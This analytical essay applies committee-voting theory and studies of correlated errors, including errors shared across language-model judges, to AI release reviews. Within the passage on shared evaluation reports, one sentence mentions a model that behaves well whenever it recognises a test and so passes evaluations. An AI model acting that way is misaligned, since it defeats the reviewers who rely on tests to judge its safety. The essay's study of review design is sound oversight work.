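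Some of that gain came from adding a better judge, as the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. The machine also made different errors from people, whose verdicts were more correlated with one another than with the machine's in five of the six datasets. The researchers could change the machine's cut-off to move the tree anywhere between a hierarchy of two people, when the machine rejects everything, and a polyarchy, when it approves everything. However, they recombined verdicts that people had already given, so they did not observe how anyone behaves when a machine or a colleague will also decide.

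### When evaluators share a verdict

The gains from larger committees shrink quickly if evaluators make the same mistakes. Suppose the five evaluators all give the same verdict on a random 10% of models, as if only one of them had judged, and judge the other 90% independently. Each still approves 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones.

| Rule | Safe models released, independent | Safe, 10% shared | Dangerous models released, independent | Dangerous, 10% shared |
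|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 92.8% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 74.4% | 0.67% | 2.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 37.5% | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Under unanimity, the committee releases about 63 times as many dangerous models as it would with independent errors. The evaluators share a single verdict in a tenth of all cases, and that verdict is wrong on 20% of dangerous models. Shared verdicts therefore lead to the release of 2% of dangerous models (0.1 × 0.2), which is nearly all of the dangerous models released. The committee still refuses most safe models. Moving from four required approvals to five halves the number of safe releases but reduces the share of dangerous models released only from 2.6% to 2.0%.

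Shared errors matter most when a wrong release could be catastrophic. If evaluators share 10% of their verdicts, the likelihood ratio of five approvals falls from 1,024 to about 18, so a unanimous vote no longer justifies a release when the loss ratio is higher than that. Adding evaluators under unanimity blocks more safe models but cannot bring the share of dangerous models released below 2%.

### Measuring shared errors in language models

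Real evaluators rarely either copy one another exactly or judge independently. Li and Hai model the range in between. Each evaluator i gives a proposal a score

$$Z_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,W+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

and approves if the score is below a cut-off, chosen so that the overall approval rate is p1 for good proposals and p2 for bad ones. W is a factor that affects all the evaluators on that proposal, such as a misleading test result, and εi is private to evaluator i. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between two evaluators' scores, and it can differ between good and bad proposals.

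With a correlation of 0.5, if one evaluator with the usual error rates approves a dangerous model, a second one also approves it about 44% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. Five such evaluators would unanimously approve about 2.4% of dangerous models and 51% of safe ones.

Adding evaluators averages out the private parts of their scores but leaves W as it was. Li and Hai therefore find that an unlimited majority still errs. If each member gives the right verdict with probability p, which must be more than one half, the majority's error rate approaches

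$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.842. Dividing by √0.5, or 0.707, gives 1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is 0.117. Members who err 20% of the time thus still err about 12% of the time together, however many of them there are.

| Correlation between members' scores | Error rate of one member | Error rate of an unlimited majority |
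|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 13.9% |
| 0.85 | 20% | 18.1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, one evaluator who errs 10% of the time does better than any number of these evaluators. Improving the evaluators, or giving them different evidence, can therefore help more than adding members.

To see how large the correlations are in practice, Li and Hai used the votes of the 28 language models from their test of thresholds, 174,384 in all. Twenty were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from ten model families. The other eight came from eight different companies and included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The four tasks consisted of:

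- 400 factual claims, each with a piece of evidence that supported or refuted it
- 400 solutions to mathematical problems, half of them with an arithmetic error that Li and Hai had inserted
- 357 short computer programs, of which 157 had an inserted fault and failed an official test
- 400 answers to questions, either true or a plausible misconception.

Each model judged every item once with random variation turned off and three times with some variation. Asking the same model again barely helped. The median correlation between a model's repeated answers was 1.00, and a majority of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Answers from open-weight models of different families had an average correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, with most pairs between about 0.24 and 0.85. By the formula for unlimited majorities, correlations in that range would leave a majority with between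 21% and 90% of the error rate of a single member who is right 80% of the time.

Choosing models from different families did not clearly help. Pairs from the same family had a lower average correlation on bad items (0.48) than pairs from different families (0.60), but the two groups also differed in size and ability. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference in correlation between the groups. A company that reviews releases with several AI models therefore can't assume that models from different developers make independent errors. It would have to measure how often they fail on the same cases.

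Enlarging the committees helped less than it would have if the models' errors were independent. When Li and Hai enlarged randomly chosen committees from three models to 25, the average loss fell by 21% on factual claims, 13% on computer programs and 11% on the truthfulness questions, but rose by 3% on mathematics. Many of the smaller models did little better than chance on the mathematics questions, and a larger committee cannot correct for members that are nearly guessing.

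Li and Hai then used the held-back half of the items to test whether knowing the correlations helps in choosing a voting rule. Their model of shared errors predicted the losses of different committees and thresholds much better than a model that assumed independence (an R² of 0.967 against 0.840, where 1 is perfect). Allowing for shared errors changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases, but it reduced the average loss only slightly, from 52.50 with thresholds set by the stakes alone to 50.77.

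This is good evidence that language models share errors, but weaker evidence of exactly how much. The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the estimation items. Li and Hai could not estimate correlations for models that approved or rejected almost everything, and they had to adjust about three quarters of the committees' correlation tables to make them mathematically consistent. The models also gave their main votes as one-word answers, without step-by-step reasoning.

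When Li and Hai let the models reason first, correlations on bad items fell among 11 open-weight models, clearly on three of the four tasks. They found no clear change among the eight companies' models, but they had few usable pairs. With reasoning, those models' average correlation went from 0.90 to 0.84 on factual claims and from 0.78 to 0.76 on truthfulness.

### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

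When evaluators' errors are independent, each additional approval strengthens the evidence that a model is safe. When errors are shared, an additional approval can weaken it. In the example with 10% shared verdicts, exactly four approvals out of five are 64 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, but five approvals are only about 18 times as likely. This is because five approvals may all repeat one mistake, whereas a single refusal shows that the evaluators did not all share a verdict on this model, so the four approvals count as separate evidence.

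In Li and Hai's model, the reversal happens only when errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. In their nine-member example, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence that a proposal is good than a vote of eight to one. Good proposals would then usually produce some disagreement, since even competent evaluators have occasional private doubts, while bad proposals would often be approved because something misled everyone at once. In Li and Hai's data, the average correlations on good and bad items were nearly equal, although some pairs of models shared more errors on bad items. The effect is therefore possible, but they did not show it to be common.

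A company that applied the calculation literally could release a model after a four-to-one vote in favor but refuse to release it after a unanimous one. This rule would be easy to manipulate, because one supporter of the release could vote against it to help it pass. It would be more sensible to check what a unanimous committee relied on before treating its agreement as strong evidence.

### Why release reviewers might err together

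Neither Li and Hai nor *The hybrid confirmation tree* studied the people who approve AI releases, so we don't know how correlated their errors are. But the causes of correlation that *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes are likely to apply. Even people who decide separately tend to use similar information and process it in similar ways. People also influence one another, especially when they decide in sequence and the later ones give weight to an earlier opinion. In a hierarchy this influence favours approval, because a proposal reaches the second evaluator only if the first has approved it.

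A shared evaluation report is probably the most important cause of shared errors. A company's safety team, executives and board may all rely on the same document about what a model can do. Suppose the report misses the danger in 10% of dangerous models, and each of five readers then approves the model 80% of the time, as if it were safe. When the report does describe the danger, each reader approves 13% of the time, so each still approves 20% of dangerous models overall. If the readers are otherwise independent, all five approve about 3.3% of dangerous models, roughly 100 times as many as with independent errors. If only four of the five must approve, 7.5% of dangerous models are released, compared with 0.67% with independent errors. A very large committee deciding by majority would release every dangerous model whose danger the report missed, which is 10% of all dangerous models.

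The company could commission a second report instead of adding a sixth reader. If another team also misses 10% of dangers, independently of the first, both reports will miss the same danger only 1% of the time. Requiring both teams to clear the model would block more safe releases, but it would address the source of the shared error. The teams need methods that fail for different reasons, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass both evaluations.

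## How evaluators change their votes when others also decide

The calculations so far assume that an evaluator's error rates don't depend on the approval rule. But an evaluator who is one of five signatories may vote differently from one who decides alone, even with the same evidence and goals. Requiring more signatures may then add less protection than the formulas predict.

### Choosing how strict to be

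Sah and Stiglitz relaxed the assumption of fixed error rates in their 1985 draft. Each evaluator observes a project's value with random error and approves the project if the observed value is above a cut-off. A higher cut-off lowers both p1 and p2.

Evaluators in a polyarchy provably choose a higher cut-off than evaluators in a hierarchy, if the hierarchy uses the same cut-off at both levels. This is because nobody rechecks an approval in a polyarchy, and some of the projects that arrive have already been rejected elsewhere, whereas in a hierarchy a colleague also checks every project that goes ahead. When error rates are fixed, a polyarchy always accepts more good projects than a hierarchy, but it may not when evaluators choose their own cut-offs.

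In their worked example, a good project gains 6 units, a bad one loses 6, and each observation of a project's value has an error equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. An observed value above 4 can come only from a good project, and one below −4 only from a bad project. Values in between are equally likely for both, so they give no information. A cut-off of 0 produces the usual approval rates, p1 = 0.8 for good projects and p2 = 0.2 for bad ones.

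If fewer than half of the projects are good, the best cut-off for the polyarchy is 4. It then accepts a project only if at least one evaluator has proof that the project is good, so it accepts 84% of good projects and no bad ones. When 40% of projects are good, the best cut-off for the hierarchy is −4. It then accepts every project that neither evaluator can prove to be bad, so it accepts all the good projects and 16% of the bad ones. In this case, the hierarchy accepts more good projects and more bad projects than the polyarchy.

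The next table gives the value per project, as a fraction of the gain from one good project.

| Share of good projects | Hierarchy, fixed errors | Polyarchy, fixed errors | Hierarchy, chosen cut-offs | Polyarchy, chosen cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 55% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

When good projects are in the minority, the hierarchy is better if evaluators' error rates are fixed, but the polyarchy is better if evaluators can choose their cut-offs. If neither evaluator finds proof either way, the project is as likely to be good as it was before the review, so it should go ahead only if most projects are good. Sah and Stiglitz suspect that bad ideas usually outnumber good ones, so they read the example as favouring polyarchy.

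That conclusion depends on evaluators sometimes having proof. If the observation errors instead follow a normal distribution, no observation completely rules out a bad project. With 40% good projects and the same accuracy at a neutral standard, a hierarchy is then slightly better than a polyarchy (0.254 against 0.250), even if the polyarchy's evaluators choose their cut-off to benefit the whole organization. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each firm instead maximizes its own profit and ignores how its rejections worsen the mix of projects the other firm receives.

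More generally, structure matters less when evaluators can adjust to it. In the main release example, two evaluators with fixed error rates are worth 0.41 per model in a hierarchy and −0.89 in a polyarchy. With normally distributed errors and the best cut-off for each structure, they are worth 0.41 in a hierarchy and 0.36 in a polyarchy. The hierarchy then releases 59% of safe models and 3.0% of dangerous ones, while the polyarchy releases 58% and 3.8%. To get this result, each evaluator in the polyarchy has to refuse about two thirds of safe models, which would take unusual discipline.

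Evaluators can also adjust better if they know what others have decided. Sah and Stiglitz point out that firms in a polyarchy could, at some cost, label the projects they reject so that the next firm can apply a stricter standard to them. A developer seeking a second opinion after a refusal would have a reason to leave the label off.

### When a doubter should approve

Evaluators may also vote against their own judgment. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, study juries that must be unanimous to convict. Each juror privately receives a piece of evidence, sometimes misleading, that points towards guilt or innocence. All the jurors want the right verdict, but under unanimity, honest or sincere voting, which means voting as one's own evidence suggests, may not be rational.

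When a single vote to acquit frees the defendant, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts should therefore decide as if the others will all vote to convict. That would mean they have all seen evidence of guilt, and their combined evidence may easily outweigh one juror's doubts, so the juror should vote to convict.

The same reasoning applies to a release that needs five signatures, with approval in place of conviction. If four evaluators follow their own judgment and the fifth has doubts about the model, four approvals and one private doubt give a likelihood ratio of 4⁴/4, or 64, at the usual error rates. The doubter should approve whenever the loss ratio β is below 64, and so should approve in the main example, where β is 5.3.

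The doubter can reason this way without seeing the other votes, because a refusal matters only if the other four approve. But if those four all relied on the same flawed report, their approvals might provide no more evidence than one approval, and the doubter should refuse.

Once all five evaluators reason this way, an approval no longer shows that someone was convinced. If they all signed regardless, their signatures would carry no information, and a doubter would again have a reason to refuse. Feddersen and Pesendorfer therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. With identical evaluators, the equilibrium is that each doubter approves with some probability s. At that probability, a doubter does equally well by approving or refusing:

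$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\left(\frac{0.8+0.2s}{0.2+0.8s}\right)^{4}=\beta$$

The first fraction is the evidence from the private doubt. The second is the evidence from one other approval, which is weaker than before because doubters now sometimes approve. For β = 5.3, the solution is s = 0.25. Each evaluator then approves 85% of safe models and 40% of dangerous ones.

| Evaluators, all must approve | Honest voting: safe released | Honest: dangerous released | Strategic voting: safe released | Strategic: dangerous released |
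|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.03% | 44.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10.7% | under 0.01% | 40.1% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 1.2% | under 0.01% | 38.1% | 1.5% |

With five evaluators and a unanimity rule, strategic voting makes wrongful releases about 30 times as frequent as honest voting does. It also releases more safe models, so unanimity is worth more to the company than it would be with honest voting (0.37 per model instead of 0.31). Requiring four of five approvals would be better in both respects, releasing 73.7% of safe models and 0.67% of dangerous ones. Under unanimity, requiring more signatures makes wrongful releases more common. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same effect in juries, where a larger jury may convict more innocent people if the verdict must be unanimous.

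In another equilibrium, two of the five evaluators sign everything and the other three vote honestly, so the company gets five signatures but only three reviews. Nobody has a reason to change, because the two who always sign know that the other three approvals would outweigh their own doubts. At 0.45 per model, this arrangement is even better than having all five vote honestly under the same rule, so signing everything can be a sensible response to a badly chosen requirement.

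### Why honest voting depends on the rule

Honest voting is an equilibrium under some rules. If a release needs k approvals, a vote matters only when exactly k − 1 of the other evaluators approve. A doubter in that position knows of k − 1 favourable judgments out of n, so the likelihood ratio is ℓ(k − 1). An evaluator who favours release knows of k, which gives ℓ(k). Both should follow their own judgment if

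$$\ell(k-1)\le\beta\le\ell(k)$$

This condition also identifies the best k. When evaluators share the company's view of the stakes and choose the rule that suits them, they have no reason to vote strategically. Under the four-of-five rule, a doubter whose vote decides the outcome faces a ratio of 4, below the 5.3 needed to approve, and so refuses.

When all five evaluators must approve, honest voting is an equilibrium if β is between 64 and 1,024, the same range in which unanimity is the best rule. Evaluators stop voting honestly when a company requires unanimity as a general precaution although fewer approvals would do, or when they think the stakes are lower than the company does. For example, if the board sets the rule for a loss ratio of 500 but the evaluators believe it is 5, they will approve despite their doubts.

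Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic voting in their 1988 article and concluded that it would not be a problem. They claimed that following one's own signal is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do, for any committee size and any required number of approvals. Their proof compares following the signal with doing the opposite. Let ψ1 and ψ2 be the chances that exactly k − 1 other members approve a good and a bad project. The advantage of following the signal is then proportional to

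$$\psi_1(2p_1-1)-\beta\,\psi_2(2p_2-1)$$

If p1 is above one half and p2 is below it, this is positive for any values of ψ1 and ψ2. But a member who is free to choose can also approve regardless of the signal. Compared with that strategy, the advantage of following the signal is proportional to

$$\beta\,\psi_2(1-p_2)-\psi_1(1-p_1)$$

In the five-evaluator example, this is negative whenever β is below 64, so honest voting is not dominant.

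Sah and Stiglitz set aside approving regardless in a footnote, because an organization that tells its members how to vote would do better to have fewer members and change the rule. That is a good reason when someone coordinates the whole committee, but it doesn't apply when each member chooses their own strategy. Their subsequent claim about dominance is about this second case.

Having the evaluators vote in sequence does not remove the problem either. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione, 2000) showed that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions also hold when jurors vote one after another, as *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* explains. In a hierarchy of five, the last evaluator can see the four earlier approvals, whereas a committee member has to imagine them.

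### Mistrials and discussion

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) replies that the jury model leaves out two features of real trials. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree usually produces a mistrial, after which the defendant may face a new jury. The 1997 working paper of the same title gives conditions under which either feature makes honest voting an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly under those conditions, unanimity leads to fewer wrong verdicts than any other rule.

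The reply about mistrials fits American criminal courts. Povilonis (2026) notes that in 49 states a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous both to convict and to acquit. A single juror who refuses to convict therefore cannot acquit the defendant, and another jury may still decide the case. In a hierarchy, one refusal is final, so the reply applies to model releases only if a refusal leads to another review.

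Whether a second review makes a doubter vote more honestly depends on how good that review is. Suppose any refusal sends the model to a second panel of five honest evaluators who have independent evidence, and delay causes no loss. If that panel requires four approvals, the first panel's doubter should still sign when β is below about 17, because the second panel would wrongly refuse too many safe models. If the second panel decides by majority, the limit falls to about 4, so at the main example's β of 5.3 the doubter would refuse and let the second panel decide.

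Discussion can solve the problem more directly. Suppose the five evaluators first hold a non-binding straw poll. If the poll favours release four to one, the combined ratio of 64 is high enough for all five to approve. If it is three to two, the ratio is only 4 and all of them should refuse. The group still votes unanimously, but it makes the same decisions as a committee that needs four of five approvals, and gains the same 0.67 per model. Nobody has a reason to lie in the poll because everyone wants the group to act on the combined evidence. If some members cared much more about one kind of error than others did, they could gain by exaggerating.

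The doubter in this example rightly signs after the discussion. An outsider who sees five signatures cannot tell whether the poll was five to zero or four to one, so the company needs to keep the poll result if it wants to know how strong the evidence was.

Discussion also has to take place. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) reports Feddersen's view that unanimity appeared to promote discussion less well than some people had thought, although supporters of the rule often argue that it forces people to listen to a dissenter. Feddersen was then studying which rules give people a reason to talk.

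### How people vote in the laboratory

Busy people may not reason about pivotal votes, because the reasoning is subtle. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether people do, using groups of three and six. Each group guessed which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and the other held the reverse. Each participant privately drew one ball, so each had evidence that was right 70% of the time. Everyone in the group earned more if its decision was correct. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed unanimity to choose the red jar, the equivalent of a conviction. Some groups held a straw poll before voting.

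Under unanimity without a poll, many participants who had drawn a blue ball voted for the red jar.

| Group size | Predicted share of blue-ball holders voting red | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 36% |
| 6 | 65% | 48% |

The effect is large for people with a simple task and direct evidence. If everyone in a group of six voted honestly, the group would wrongly and unanimously choose red 0.07% of the time. If blue-ball holders vote red 48% of the time and red-ball holders always do, the figure rises to 6.6%. Strategic voting at the predicted rate would raise it to 18.6%.

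Contrary to the theory's most alarming prediction, the groups made fewer mistakes equivalent to a wrongful conviction under unanimity than under majority rule. Some participants with red balls voted blue, apparently by mistake, and under unanimity one such vote is enough to prevent a wrongful conviction. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that a model in which people respond to incentives but make random mistakes explained the results better than one that assumed perfect strategic reasoning.

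Unanimity probably still protects against wrongful releases, but much less than one would predict by multiplying the error rates of evaluators who vote honestly. The participants knew exactly how reliable everyone's evidence was, which made the inference easier. People who review AI models don't know this about their colleagues, but they may still give in to the majority, because they can think "the others must have seen something I missed" without calculating anything.

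In *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* (2023), Henning Piezunka and Oliver Schilke ran experiments in which people voted on investments under rules that required different degrees of agreement. People were more willing to approve an investment when the rule demanded more agreement. A stricter rule therefore makes a given set of votes less likely to be enough for approval, but it also makes each person more likely to vote in favour.

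### Relying on the next checker

Strategic voters still examine the evidence. It is more damaging when evaluators examine it less carefully because someone else will check. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan asks whether adding guards at nuclear sites always makes them more secure. He warns that people may shirk when they know others share their duty, and that an organization may respond to an extra safeguard by taking more risks.

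Shirking is worse than leniency because it can let through more dangerous models without letting through more safe ones, whereas a lenient evaluator approves more of both. Suppose two signatories must both approve a release. Each still approves 80% of safe models, but relying on the other raises each one's approval of dangerous models from 20% to 45%. Together they release about 20% of dangerous models, the same as one careful signatory would, but they refuse 36% of safe models instead of 20%, so the second signature has made the company worse off.

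The temptation to check less carefully grows with the number of evaluators. When one evaluator decides alone, every dangerous model they miss is released. With one careful colleague, only 20% of those models are released, because the colleague stops the rest. With four, only 0.16% are. An evaluator who finds the work burdensome can easily conclude that another hour of it will make no difference. But the 0.16% figure assumes that the other four check carefully, so it is wrong if all five reason this way and check less.

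Sagan's second warning is that a developer with more checks in place may submit riskier models. With honest voting, a second signature cuts the share of dangerous models that get released from 20% to 4%, so the developer would have to submit five times as many dangerous models to cancel the benefit. If the signatories have also become careless, a much smaller increase would cancel it.

Sah and Stiglitz also studied effort by letting evaluators pay for more accurate observations. They found that firms in a polyarchy tend to overestimate the return to careful screening. A rival would have accepted some of the good projects that a firm finds, so the firm gains more than the whole system does. In a hierarchy, more accurate screening at the first level improves the set of projects that reaches the second, but it costs more because the first level sees every project. They could not say in general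 which structure produces more accurate evaluations.

A common criticism of bureaucracies is that collective decisions make it hard to reward or punish people individually. A company that records only the final decision has this problem. If five people approve the release of a dangerous model, the company cannot tell which of them missed a visible warning and which had no way of seeing it.

Concern for reputation can hide this information even when everyone has done the work. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee whose members want to make a good decision and also to appear well informed. Well-informed experts tend to agree, so open disagreement suggests that some members are poorly informed. Members therefore have a reason to argue in private and agree in public. A unanimous statement from such a committee may reveal little about how much doubt there was.

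Visser and Swank also find that concern for reputation makes the less expected decision more attractive, because going against the initial expectation suggests that the members know something. If everyone expects a model to be released, this could make a committee too willing to refuse it. If everyone expects a refusal, the committee could become too willing to approve it. Concern for reputation therefore doesn't always weaken a safety review, but it does make the committee's vote a less reliable indication of its evidence.

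### Private votes and written reasons

A private vote before discussion addresses several of these problems. It records what each evaluator thought before hearing the others, and it shows the group how many of them have doubts. Guarnaschelli and colleagues provide some direct evidence for a related procedure, a straw poll before the final vote. Most participants reported the colour they had drawn, and the final votes depended heavily on the poll's result. The experiment did not test whether a private vote makes people examine the evidence more carefully, because participants received their evidence without having to pay or work for it.

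The company must also decide how the private votes count. If they are only advice, evaluators with shared goals have good reason to be honest. If each one is a veto, the poll amounts to holding the unanimous vote earlier, and doubters have the same reason to approve as before. A company could avoid this by setting the number of approvals required according to the stakes and treating the first, private votes as final, but evaluators would then lose the chance to learn from one another before deciding.

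The case for written reasons is more speculative, because none of the experiments described here tested them. In principle, written reasons let a reader distinguish an evaluator who found evidence of safety from one who trusted the other four, which a signature cannot do. They should also make shirking easier to detect if the evaluators write them before seeing each other's work. Reasons written afterwards are easy to copy, so a reader could mistake five similar paragraphs for independent reviews when only one evaluator did the work.

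## Evidence from investment funds, venture capital and NASA

People in laboratory experiments vote differently when the voting rule changes, but firms and public agencies make more complicated decisions than guesses about coloured balls. To test the models on real organizations, a researcher needs to know who had to agree to each decision, which proposals the organization rejected, and how the rejected proposals would have turned out. Most organizations keep poor records of the proposals they reject, and usually nobody learns what would have happened if they had been approved.

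### Mutual funds and the stocks they didn't buy

Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares and other assets, are an exception. American funds must report their holdings every quarter, and a stock a fund ignores still has a market price, so anyone can check later whether ignoring it was a mistake. Csaszar used these records for the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's model. He studied 609 stock funds that made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007.

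He took each fund's structure from descriptions by Morningstar, an investment research firm. In 233 funds, several managers decided jointly, which he treated as a hierarchy. In 52, several managers could each buy without the others' agreement, as in a polyarchy. The other 324 had a single manager.

To identify errors of omission, Csaszar listed the stocks that each fund could reasonably have bought. He included only those the fund had held at some time in the last seven quarters, so that he would not count it as an error when a utilities fund didn't buy a technology company. Failing to buy a stock on the list was an error of omission if the stock did at least as well as the list's average over the next quarter. Buying one that did worse than that average was an error of commission.

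Funds buy different numbers of stocks from lists of different lengths, so Csaszar compared each fund with 100,000 imaginary funds that bought the same number of stocks at random from the same list. A positive score in the next table means that the fund's errors cost more than the average random fund's. Scores are in standard deviations.

| Structure | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Omission score | Commission score |
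|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one manager can buy | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Single manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| All managers must agree | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

The polyarchies had lower omission scores and higher commission scores than the hierarchies, as the model predicts. After Csaszar adjusted for the fund's size, its parent company's size, market risk and type of stock, the gaps were 0.16 for omission and 0.15 for commission. Single managers scored in between, but he could not clearly distinguish them from the hierarchies. Structure alone explained less than 1% of the variation in either score.

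Csaszar calculates that lowering one of these scores by 0.15 would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%. But the two differences cancel out, so neither structure had an overall advantage. By contrast, Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* reports that Saurin Patel, Sergei Sarkissian and Yu Xia found that more egalitarian teams tend to earn higher returns. An egalitarian team is not necessarily a polyarchy, though, because its members may still need one another's agreement.

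The polyarchies also bought more stocks. Csaszar describes the adjusted difference as 30% to 50%, but his regression coefficients are on a logarithmic scale and correspond to 72% to 91%. This difference is the most direct support for the model, although some of it may have a simpler cause. In one fund, three firms each chose ten stocks for their own part of the portfolio. Such a fund would hold many stocks even if its managers never disagreed.

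The error scores are harder to interpret, because comparing funds with random ones of the same size removes the effect the model predicts. For example, when the two evaluators judge 100 good and 100 bad proposals in a hierarchy, they accept 68, of which 4 are bad, while a random choice of 68 would include 34 bad ones. In a polyarchy they accept 132, of which 36 are bad, while a random choice of 132 would include 66. Both structures make 30 fewer errors of commission and 30 fewer errors of omission than random choice.

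If a fund buys a fixed number of stocks, each bad stock it avoids leaves room for a good one, so the number of bad stocks it buys and the number of good stocks it misses rise and fall together. Csaszar's scores for the two errors can move in opposite directions because he weighted errors by the size of the return. The polyarchies' scores therefore mean that they bought stocks with bigger gains and bigger losses. Managers may choose more volatile stocks when no cautious colleague can stop them, but companies may also give independence to managers who already prefer such stocks. Csaszar adjusted for how strongly each fund moves with the market, which captures only part of a stock's volatility.

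This second explanation remains possible because nobody assigned the structures at random. A smaller problem is that Csaszar observed each fund's structure only once, in December 2007, and assumed unanimity if a description named several managers without explaining how they decided. His list also leaves out any stock that a fund rejected throughout the seven quarters, which could hide a strict committee's most persistent omissions. He got similar results with a wider list drawn from all funds in the same category.

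A fund's decision-making structure had no detectable effect on mistakes in selling. Fund managers told Csaszar that they deliberate over purchases but often sell through semi-automatic procedures, such as an order to sell if the price falls to a set level. A voting rule can hardly affect sales made this way, because nobody votes on them.

### Letting one partner champion a start-up

Some investors use different approval rules at different stages of investment. For *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% let a single partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% let one partner go ahead unless someone used a veto. At the next stage only 20% let one partner decide,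 and the share fell further for more mature companies.

Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the pattern can't be fully explained by bold firms investing early and cautious ones investing late. The partners also seem to follow the rule. In 90% of the committees, one enthusiastic partner was enough in practice to get a seed investment approved, so partners with a veto rarely used it.

According to *Catching outliers* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2024), the firms say they do this to catch the few companies that become enormously successful. In data on 8,603 investment rounds, at least three quarters of seed investments returned nothing, while the top 1% returned at least 125 times the stake. From the third major round onwards, the top 1% returned at least 20 times the stake.

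These returns lower the loss ratio, but not enough to explain the champion rule. Suppose one seed investment in 100 returns 125 times the stake and the other 99 return nothing. The loss ratio β is then 99/124, or about 0.8. With the five balanced evaluators from the earlier examples, a majority would still be the best rule.

Malenko and colleagues explain the rule by assuming that partners judge different things. One may know the technology, another the market and a third the founders. In their model, a company's value is the sum of these characteristics, and each partner sees only one. If extreme values are common enough, an exceptional company usually has one exceptional strength and is mediocre otherwise. Most partners then see nothing special, and a majority vote would reject it. If extreme values are rare, the best companies tend to be good in many respects, so requiring more agreement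 makes sense.

In a numerical example, a fund making 25 investments has a 55.7% chance of finding at least one that returns ten times the stake if one of five partners can approve an investment alone, 20.2% if a majority must agree, and 15% if all five must. These numbers come from the model's assumptions. The survey does not link any firm's voting rule to its returns, and the return data leave out more than half of the rounds because their results were missing. Seed investments are usually small, and a firm can refuse to put in more money later, so partners may not think each one is worth a full vote.

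A little evidence on outcomes comes from Tristan Fitzgerald and Korok Ray's study of decisions at one start-up accelerator, a programme that supports new companies. *Discussion of "Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty"* (Hacamo, 2025) summarizes their finding that consensus rules were better on average at detecting good start-ups, although a champion may be better at finding outliers. Judges working alone also favoured founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling, and this bias largely disappeared when they worked in groups. Discussion can therefore remove a bias that a single champion would act on.

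Malenko and colleagues show that a champion rule also loses its advantage if partners push pet projects for their own benefit. Even when partners share goals, changing the rule may disappoint. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) describes how the firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson, after missing many companies that went on to succeed, began to let one committee member approve an investment. The paper warns that a new threshold may not have the intended effect, because people may also change how they vote.

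The argument about different expertise supports the opposite conclusion for AI releases, because the extreme outcomes are losses. Suppose each evaluator checks a model for a different danger, and a catastrophe would usually come from one severe danger rather than several moderate ones. If four evaluators find nothing wrong in their own fields but the fifth finds a catastrophic risk, the company should refuse the release, so each specialist needs a veto. In the earlier examples, four approvals could outweigh one refusal because all five evaluators were answering the same question, but an expert on cyberattacks cannot correct a biologist's mistake.

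### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. The launch was an error of commission, whereas delaying a launch that would have gone well is an error of omission.

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann (1993) asks how far NASA's organization was responsible for the accident. He extends Martin Landau's work on redundancy in public agencies, which treats duplication as a protection against failure, to cover both types of error. Both matter because a second required approval guards against accidents but adds needless delays.

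Heimann applies this theory to NASA before and after the accident. His 1997 book, *Acceptable Risks*, also compares NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Case studies of two agencies can show whether the theory fits their histories, but they cannot give an effect size to compare with Csaszar's.

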